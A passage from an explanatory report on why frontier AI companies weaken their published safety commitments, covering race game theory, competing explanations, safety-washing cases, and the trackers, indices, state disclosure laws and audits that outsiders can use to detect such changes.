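The 75% figure excludes new commitments; when they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also counts every commitment equally, so losing a pledge to pause counts as much as losing a detail about monitoring. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu. This is a weakness in a study of Anthropic and its rivals, because Anthropic makes Claude. Even so, the figures for Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's second version are too lopsided for a few coding errors to explain.

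Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's new framework strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. Both appeared in April 2026, two months after Anthropic had cited competition as a reason for dropping its pledge. Any explanation based on competition also has to account for these two frameworks.

### A race in which both firms skip safety

The usual argument is that a company that spends time on safety loses to one that doesn't. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game in which two firms race through W rounds of development towards a prize, B. A careful firm moves at speed 1. A firm that skips safety moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

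The full model also includes the cost of safety work, income from products along the way, and the chance that someone catches a firm skipping safety. These hardly matter when the prize is large and close, which leaves four simple payoffs.

Suppose Northlight and one rival are racing for $10 billion over 100 rounds, so the prize per round (B/W) is $100 million. Skipping safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of a setback.

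| Northlight | Rival | Northlight's average payoff per round | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | B/2W | $50 million |
| Skips safety | Careful | (1 − p)sB/W | $75 million |
| Careful | Skips safety | About 0 | About 0 |
| Skips safety | Skips safety | (1 − p)sB/2W | $37.5 million |

If the rival is careful, Northlight earns $75 million by skipping safety and $50 million by being careful. If the rival skips safety, Northlight earns $37.5 million by doing the same and almost nothing by being careful. Northlight therefore skips safety whatever it expects the rival to do, and the rival reasons the same way. Each earns $37.5 million a round, although each would have earned $50 million if both had been careful.

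This doesn't happen at every level of risk. The two firms do better when both are careful if

B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues then ask which behaviour would spread if firms tended to copy whoever earned more. Safety spreads if being careful pays better for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either:

B/2W + 0 > (1 − p)sB/W + (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

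With s at 1.5, both firms earn more if both skip safety when the risk of a setback is below 33%. Above 78%, the risk is enough to keep them careful. Between these limits, they would be better off if both were careful, but skipping safety spreads anyway. With five firms, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that skips safety.

The pressure also depends on how close a decisive advance seems. When it is far away, careful firms usually do better, unless the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are both low. The model therefore predicts that safety will decline as companies come to believe the advance is near.

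Two assumptions limit what we can conclude from this model. First, payoffs are averaged per round, which rewards finishing early. If Northlight cared only about the total, skipping safety against a careful rival would give it a 50% chance of $10 billion. That is worth $5 billion on average, the same as its half share if both firms were careful. Second, the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. Even if both firms prefer to skip safety when the risk is low, members of the public who might be harmed could disagree.

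The game also models what companies do rather than what they say, so it can explain why a company would skip a test but not whether the company would admit it.

### What would let rivals cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined when companies could escape this kind of trap. They argue that a company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, or if it has more to gain when everyone is. They argue that the same is true if it loses less by being the only careful one, gains less by exploiting a careful rival, or expects a worse outcome when everyone skips safety.

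Trust alone wouldn't help Northlight, which earns more by skipping safety even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. But suppose a regulator fines any firm that skips safety $30 million a round. Skipping safety now earns $45 million against a careful rival and $7.5 million against a careless one. If q is the probability that the rival is careful, Northlight should be careful when

50q > 45q + 7.5(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 0.6.

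With the fine, Northlight needs only 60% confidence in its rival, so external rules and voluntary co-operation can support each other.

Askell and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers already penalise them for failures. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The nuclear industry's own inspection body is widely considered more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties.

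AI companies' safety frameworks lack most of these supports. Each company makes and can revise its promises alone. By contrast, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends Han's game so that two firms promise each other to be careful and a firm that breaks the promise faces punishment. California can now act against a company that breaks its own framework, but the company may still weaken the framework first.

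*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the game and finds that paying them only for catching unsafe firms would undermine enforcement. Companies adjust to how closely regulators look, so a regulator that deters them would catch nobody and earn nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

Askell and colleagues stress that they are analysing pessimistic scenarios. Being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later companies can learn from a leader's research and mistakes. In that case, companies would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

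### How much evidence there is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the same pressures cautiously. It says companies "may face" a trade-off between releasing products faster and reducing risk, and one that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The report finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and notes that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

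In a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, respondents gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. These figures reflect expert judgment about the risk and do not show why any particular company changed a rule.

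*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the race game on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

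The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this result was less stable and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

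The experiment's result fits the idea that companies respond to careless rivals. But every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, while a company has lawyers, investors, safety staff and a reputation to protect.

### Competition and the other explanations

The companies' statements are some of the best evidence that competition explains the changes. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that its new approach was "driven by a collective action problem". OpenAI later said that its 2026 pause had hurt it competitively. These statements deserve some weight, but blaming rivals makes a company look better when it lowers a standard. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, said its main purpose was to fix design flaws.

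The clauses about rivals are harder to explain without competition. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a condition in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April, so all three allowed for rivals' conduct within about six months. They may have been responding to the same pressure, or the precedent may have made it easier for the later ones to act. None appears to have publicly invoked its clause, so the clauses show that the companies worried about careless rivals, but not that those rivals affected a particular release.

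The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of its motive than it looks. OpenAI published its looser framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1, but this could be a coincidence. If four companies each released a model every 60 days on unrelated schedules, a framework published on a random date would have about a 68% chance of falling within a week of at least one launch. A revision that follows an inconvenient test result is more informative, but outsiders rarely learn of such results.

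Learning from experience could also explain the changes. After more than two years with its policy, Anthropic said it had learned "a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings". Some changes do look like the result of learning, such as OpenAI's decision to stop rerunning weapons tests on models trained to refuse. But learning should also lead companies to tighten some rules, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy strengthened only four existing commitments while weakening, removing or moving 56. It also added 26 new commitments, which makes the changes less one-sided, but learning probably doesn't explain all of them.

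Some of the old requirements also looked unworkable. Karnofsky, for example, thought Anthropic could not build protection from state-backed hackers in time. Competition is part of this explanation too, because time was short only if Anthropic kept developing models as fast as it wanted to. A company without close rivals could more easily have waited.

Political pressure explains the dispute over military use better than competition does, because a powerful customer demanded specific permissions. It does not explain the end of the pause pledge well, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand two days after ending the pledge. Axios saw a role for competition in the military dispute too, because when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to take its place.

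Legal compliance gives companies a different reason to weaken promises, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. It can also lead them to move commitments elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it put those on security audits in a separate compliance document. Yet California's law does not seem to have made weakening more common. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. But companies knew the law was coming, and twelve revisions are too few to rule out an effect.

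Investors may also want faster releases whether or not there is a close rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest between firms from two other reasons to hurry: firms value earlier gains more highly, and they do not bear all of the harm they might cause. A monopolist could have both reasons. Investors' wishes might also explain why OpenAI shortened its mission statement, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

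Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, competition can explain a company's later decisions, but it doesn't excuse the company's part in creating the competitive pressure.

Companies have also acted against their competitive interests. Anthropic lost Pentagon business and later delayed a training run, while OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. These decisions show that competition does not dictate everything a company does, but they do not refute the race argument. Askell and colleagues note that a leader far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed, and Anthropic had released the most capable public model only two months before announcing its delay.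 Its lead was probably short, but it was in a better position to wait than a company struggling to catch up.

Competition is the best explanation for the clauses about rivals, and it probably contributed to the weaker pause commitments and shorter tests. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's mission statement and for the stricter rules that Google DeepMind and Meta adopted in April 2026. It also doesn't explain why companies left some changes out of their changelogs, since Anthropic blamed its rivals in February 2026 and still said clearly what it was giving up.

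### What would separate the causes

Internal records would be the most useful evidence of why a company changed a commitment. Suppose Northlight loosened a threshold in June. If its staff had proposed the change in January and cited faulty tests, learning would be the more likely cause. If the proposal first appeared the week after a rival's launch, competition would be more likely. If it followed a failed test of Northlight's own model, the company may simply have wanted to release the model. Outsiders usually see only the June document. The FTC's subpoenas may give regulators more of the internal records, but the public won't necessarily see them.

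Researchers could also compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure. Zhu's data allow a crude version of this comparison. Naver, a South Korean internet company that isn't competing to build the world's most capable models, weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments it changed. That share, 73%, is close to the average for all seven companies, which suggests that companies can weaken commitments without being in a frontier race. But 15 changes are very few, and Naver's earlier framework is public only as an English summary. Following one company as its lead grows and shrinks would be a better test, because leaders and culture would vary less than they do between companies.

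Fernández Domingos and Han wrote in July 2026 that direct evidence on races and unsafe development was still limited. Zhu studied real companies but measured how their documents changed, without trying to infer why.

### Which cases count as safety-washing

Competition might explain why a company gives a false impression of its safety, but it does not make the impression any less false.

Anthropic's presentation of its pause pledge from October 2024 to February 2026 best fits the definition of safety-washing, because the exception for ordinary rivals appeared only in a footnote. Nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead, but the definition does not require intent. Anthropic's August 2026 letter to Congress was also misleading about its models' behaviour, though the company publicly corrected this within a week.

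OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a narrower case, because OpenAI disclosed that misalignment safeguards were missing, though in a note that many readers would have missed. Google also gave a misleading impression when it presented its Gemma models' results on BBQ's reading questions as a safety result.

Zhu found another possible example at Google DeepMind. When the company announced version 3.0 of its framework, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the same revision removed the only number from its threshold for AI research. "Sharpened" may be a fair description of the changes to other levels, but it is misleading for this one.

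Most of the other cases are better described as weakening. Companies made several of these changes openly, including the end of the pause pledge and the new rules on military use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind left some of their changes unannounced or unexplained. Such omissions make changes hard to notice, but they are safety-washing only if the company gives the impression that the old protection still exists.

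The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to a broken or delayed promise than to safety-washing, because users could see that there was no model card. OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1 was also visible. OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its mission is weak evidence of either safety-washing or a weakening of its commitments. Meta's new labels are the opposite of safety-washing, because they make its rules sound looser than they are.

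## How outsiders can track changes in safety terms

The easiest way to track safety commitments is to compare versions of a company's documents, which anyone can do if the older versions are still available. When Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, Zhu used the older version to show that the company had removed the only number from one of them. This method fails when a company starts to interpret the same text differently, so outsiders also need evidence of what companies do.

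### Comparing two versions of a framework

Outsiders first need a dated copy of every document the company might change, saved before any revision. These documents include the framework, the usage policy, recent system cards and the web pages that advertise them, because a charge of safety-washing depends on what the company was claiming at the time. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks of at least eleven companies and is a good guide to what to save.

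Some companies make changes easier to track. Anthropic lists all the versions of its RSP on one page, and by late May 2026 it offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for version 3.0, the rewrite that ended the pause pledge. A marked-up comparison of a complete rewrite would show changes on nearly every line anyway, so it works better to list the old commitments and look for each in the new text, and then in the company's other documents in case it has moved.

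For smaller revisions, a word processor can produce the comparison in seconds. The reader then lists every defined term, including those in footnotes, and records each change to a verb, condition, exclusion or decision-maker. Suppose Northlight, the invented company, has this rule:

> Before releasing a model, Northlight will have outside testers confirm that its filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If the testers do not confirm this, the chief safety officer must delay the release. "Release" means giving access to anyone outside Northlight.

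A year later the rule reads:

> Before releasing a model, Northlight will assess whether its filters stop 99% of attempts to get significant help with a biological or chemical weapon, unless similar help is available elsewhere. If the filters do not, Northlight's leadership may delay the release. "Release" means giving the public access, excluding previews for selected customers.

| What to record | Old version | New version | Effect |
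|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | "Release" means access for anyone outside Northlight | "Release" means access for the public | Looser |
| Exclusion | None | Previews for selected customers | Looser |
| Verb | "Must delay" | "May delay" | Looser |
| Condition | None | No duty if similar help is available elsewhere | Looser |
| Decision-maker | Chief safety officer | Leadership | Unclear |
| Tester | Outsiders | Northlight | Looser |
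| Threshold | 99% of attempts to get "help" | 99% of attempts to get "significant help" | Looser |
| Scope | Biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons | Stricter |

Northlight could truthfully announce that it had kept its 99% standard and extended it to chemical weapons.

The best way to find out whether an edit matters is to apply both versions to the same hypothetical model. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon and 30 succeed. The filters have stopped 97%, so under the old rule the chief safety officer must delay the release. The new rule adds the word "significant", which is easy to overlook in a marked-up comparison. Northlight's staff can now decide that 22 of the 30 answers gave only minor help and leave them out of the count. That leaves 8 failures, so the filters are counted as stopping 99.2% and the model passes.

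Finally, outsiders can compare their list of changes with the company's own changelog. The comparison shows which changes the company thought worth mentioning, though an omission does not prove bad faith. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog, for instance, left out the wider exception for rivals.

A reader using this method would have found nothing wrong when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, because the framework had not changed. To catch a reinterpretation, the reader also needs a record of launches. Before each launch, the reader writes down what the framework requires, and afterwards adds what the system card reports and how the company explains any difference. In Northlight's case, a reader who had written down "outside testers" would notice a system card that mentioned only internal ones. This record still depends on what the company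 discloses. If Northlight hired outside testers but gave them three days instead of the three weeks they used to get, the framework and system card might not show it.

### Who already keeps track

Several organisations do part of this tracking. Open Terms Archive has automatically checked the policies of generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025, and covers 56 documents from 12 services. It aims to show how providers regulate the use of their products, so it is better suited to tracking usage rules than safety frameworks. Its great advantage is that it keeps copies the companies do not control.

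ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service, also covers safety frameworks, along with other policies at 59 AI platforms. It was still logging changes in autumn 2026. It rates how important the changes are, but readers should check these ratings themselves, because one entry rated "high" begins with a change of company name in xAI's terms of service.

The Midas Project adds human judgement. According to Gallagher, its Watchtower dashboard records both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sorts the cases by whether a company evaded, ignored or changed the rules. Staff also ask companies for explanations, which is how the group obtained Google's account of the Deep Think update. This makes Watchtower one of the few trackers that can detect when a company reinterprets a commitment. But the Midas Project campaigns against the companies it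 monitors, so its findings are best read as well-researched accusations, alongside the original documents.

The same group examined how sixteen companies had followed up on their promises at the Seoul summit and concluded in February 2025 that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group was still making complaints about OpenAI in September 2026, but some entries on its trackers may be out of date.

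The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that two other trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, had not been updated since September 2025. Both are by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and projects that depend on one person are vulnerable to such gaps. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' frameworks, had updated its ratings that month.

All these trackers work mainly from what companies write. Dai, Lurie and colleagues instead tested the models repeatedly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Their system, AI Watchman, records which of more than 400 social issues a model refuses to discuss. They applied it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek, and found it could detect policy changes, including some the companies had not announced.

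The approach could reveal that a safety filter had weakened while the framework stayed the same, but it would not explain why. A model may refuse less often because the company changed its policy, fixed a filter that blocked harmless questions, or released a new version that behaves differently. Testing whether a model helps with weapons would also be harder than testing it on social issues, since outsiders would need experts to judge the answers and a safe way to handle them.

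### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which comes out twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

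| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

(One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

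The overall grade is a poor way to detect weakened commitments. Anthropic had a C+ in the previous edition and kept it after dropping its pause pledge. Each area makes up one sixth of the total, so losing a full letter grade for its framework would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by only 0.17. The average also hides differences between areas, such as Anthropic's B+ for sharing information and D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

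The reviewers' comments are more useful. They described the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as a "moving goalpost". One reviewer accused companies of safety-washing, complaining that they were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks were marginal. A company could do this without breaking a promise or revising its framework.

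The index also shows how a claim can become broader as people repeat it. In its detailed findings, one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary attributes those words to "reviewers" and applies them to all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes the judgement to "the panel". Readers have to go back to the detailed findings to check how widely the reviewers shared this view, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

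Axios also points to the panel's leanings. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models carefully.

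The panel's leanings matter most for grades that depend on judgement, such as whether a plan for controlling superhuman AI is credible. They matter much less for factual findings, such as that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a framework.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. The company releases its model weights, so its business customers can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can scrutinise the models. The objection has some merit. For example, one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once they have the weights. But customers with the weights can also remove every control, and Mistral cannot recall the weights afterwards. A company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework.

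The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index can therefore show that a company has dropped a commitment, but it cannot easily show whether the company still follows the practice.

### What disclosure laws add

State laws now require some of the disclosure that outsiders rely on to track changes. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives companies 30 days to publish a changed framework, so a company can operate under a new rule for weeks before anyone outside sees it. The law doesn't require companies to mark what changed or keep old versions online, so outsiders still need their own copies.

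SB 53 is more useful against the wordplay around some 2025 releases. A developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The statute defines "frontier model" by the computing power used in training, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by giving a sufficiently large model another label. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and a release is not exempt just because it is experimental.

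The law exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model. Google said it uses experimental releases to collect feedback, so it might have claimed this exemption for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the claim would be weak for a model open to hundreds of millions of people. The law also leaves a gap for updates. It requires a new report when a developer has "substantially modified" a model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial.

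A company that announces a stronger policy than it has could violate the ban on misleading statements. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that danger but makes violations harder to prove.

Lawmakers added this exception while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Gallagher doubts that such a penalty would deter a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion. Relative to that valuation, a $1 million fine is like fining someone with $100,000 about 14 cents. The publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than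 the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's rules on publication, changes and truthfulness, but it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. The state's new AI office may also add reporting requirements, so it could ask for marked-up comparisons without a new statute.

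Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar 30-day rule for changes, but from 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must report material deviations from the law's framework requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

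These audits should be good at finding reinterpretations. An auditor could ask Northlight why it treated a million subscribers as "selected customers" and see internal records that a watchdog cannot. But the auditor would have no reason to object if Northlight had first rewritten the rule. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the Illinois audits assess whether a company follows its own framework. A proposed federal bill, GAAIA, would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate.

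In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Gallagher describes the code's duties to publish and follow a framework as similar to those in the American laws, but they apply only to companies that sign the code. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the code and published a marked-up comparison when it revised the example. METR warned that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company could faithfully follow a similar framework and still take too much risk.

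Outsiders who find a violation generally cannot enforce these state laws. In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its safety framework, and according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law creates no private right to sue either. The laws may also not last, since the White House recommended overriding state AI laws in March 2026. Gallagher found no federal requirement for safety frameworks among the White House's proposals.

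### Why it matters that companies keep two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and said the RSP would remain voluntary. Since May 2026, OpenAI has similarly kept its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

Suppose Northlight's voluntary policy promises that filters will stop 99% of dangerous requests, while its compliance framework promises "appropriate safeguards". Northlight then releases a model whose filters stop 90%.

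| Check | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Did Northlight keep its promise? | No | Arguably |
| Would an Illinois auditor report a deviation? | Probably not, if the audit covers only the compliance framework | Only if 90% is not "appropriate" |
| If Northlight deletes the promise, must it publish a justification? | Probably not | Yes, if the change is material |

Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to reducing risks, and that the RSP describes what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

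Companies have a legitimate reason to keep voluntary safety commitments in a separate document from legally enforceable ones. If every ambitious goal exposed a company to a lawsuit, its lawyers would remove those goals. A voluntary document lets the company promise more than the law requires. But the company should make clear which promises the state can enforce, and readers should compare both documents whenever either changes.

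Anthropic said that SB 53 would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and system cards. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the pause pledge from its RSP. Anthropic treats the RSP as separate from the framework that SB 53 requires, and under that division, it disclosed the change voluntarily.

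California might not accept the division. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which also describes the RSP and the Preparedness Framework well. Its ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Northlight advertised its 99% filters after learning that they stopped only 90%, the state could sue over the advertisement no matter which document contained the promise. It is less clear whether breaking a promise about future conduct makes that promise a misleading statement.

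### Prospectuses, staff, lawsuits and evaluators

A company selling shares has a reason to disclose bad news, because investors can sue if it hides something important. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's training delay and its finding that it had met its threshold for automated research were in its share prospectus but not on its safety pages.

A prospectus can reveal a decision or an interpretation that does not appear in any safety framework. It is much less likely to mention a changed definition, unless the change affects the business. Lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning that safeguards "may fail" is weak evidence that they have failed.

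Employees can learn of a change before it happens. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents such a channel as an Illinois improvement on California's law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

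These protections cover violations of a safety framework better than lawful changes to it. An engineer who sees Northlight release a model without the tests its compliance framework requires can report a violation. But if the board lawfully deletes the requirement, the engineer has nothing to report under the statute unless the deletion creates a serious danger. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, and the law does not protect reports to journalists.

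Company policies can fill some of these gaps. In March 2026 Anthropic announced more channels for reporting breaches of the RSP and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could help when a commitment is reinterpreted and an employee may be unsure what the wording requires. However, policies don't guarantee a safe culture. The index's reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

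Lawsuits can make internal records and sworn testimony public. The public learned from the case between Musk and Altman that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed. California's suit against OpenAI could produce more, because the state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and would need to compare them with the company's conduct. In principle, such a case can expose all five kinds of change and the motives behind them. But it may take years, a settlement could leave the main questions unanswered, and until a court rules, the complaint is only one side's account.

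Outside evaluators who work within a company, with access like an employee's, can find out about changes in safety terms much sooner. They can see how close the company is to a threshold, as METR did with Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report, and whether the company's stated interpretation fits its data.

The companies still have some control over what evaluators publish. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could redact material from METR's reports. Readers should therefore check who could remove material, whether the evaluator marks each removal, and whether it says the missing material would change its findings.

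The index reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so those tests could not have informed the decision to let staff use the model.

### Which changes each source can catch

| Source | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of versions, by hand or automated | Redefined terms, moved thresholds, added conditions, deleted text | Reinterpretations |
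| Record of launches, such as Watchtower's cases | Reinterpretations that a system card or spokesperson reveals | Undisclosed practice |
| Repeated tests of models | Looser behaviour after any kind of change | The kind of change and the reason for it |
| AI Safety Index | Large deletions and conditions, such as those affecting pause pledges | Small redefinitions, and anything between editions |
| Publication duties in state laws and the EU code | All four kinds of textual change, if material and in the compliance document | Changes to a voluntary policy, and most reinterpretations |
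| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Reinterpretations that depart from the compliance framework | Weak rules that the company follows |
| Prospectuses | Reinterpretations and threshold decisions that matter to investors | Most changes of wording |
| Whistleblowers and lawsuits | All five kinds, if someone comes forward or sues | Lawful changes that nobody challenges |
| Evaluators inside a company | Reinterpretations, and thresholds that no longer match the data | Anything outside their access or lost to redactions |

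Changes to a document's wording are now fairly hard to hide from someone who saves each version. Outsiders can still easily miss a change in how a company interprets the same wording, and they usually learn of it after the model is available. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle disputes over what a framework means before release.

Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and Gallagher partly agrees. But a body could help without writing standards. If Northlight wasn't sure whether a preview counted as a release, it could ask the body before the launch, and the body could publish its answer and reasons. Outsiders could then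 add that interpretation to their archive and compare it with the next one.
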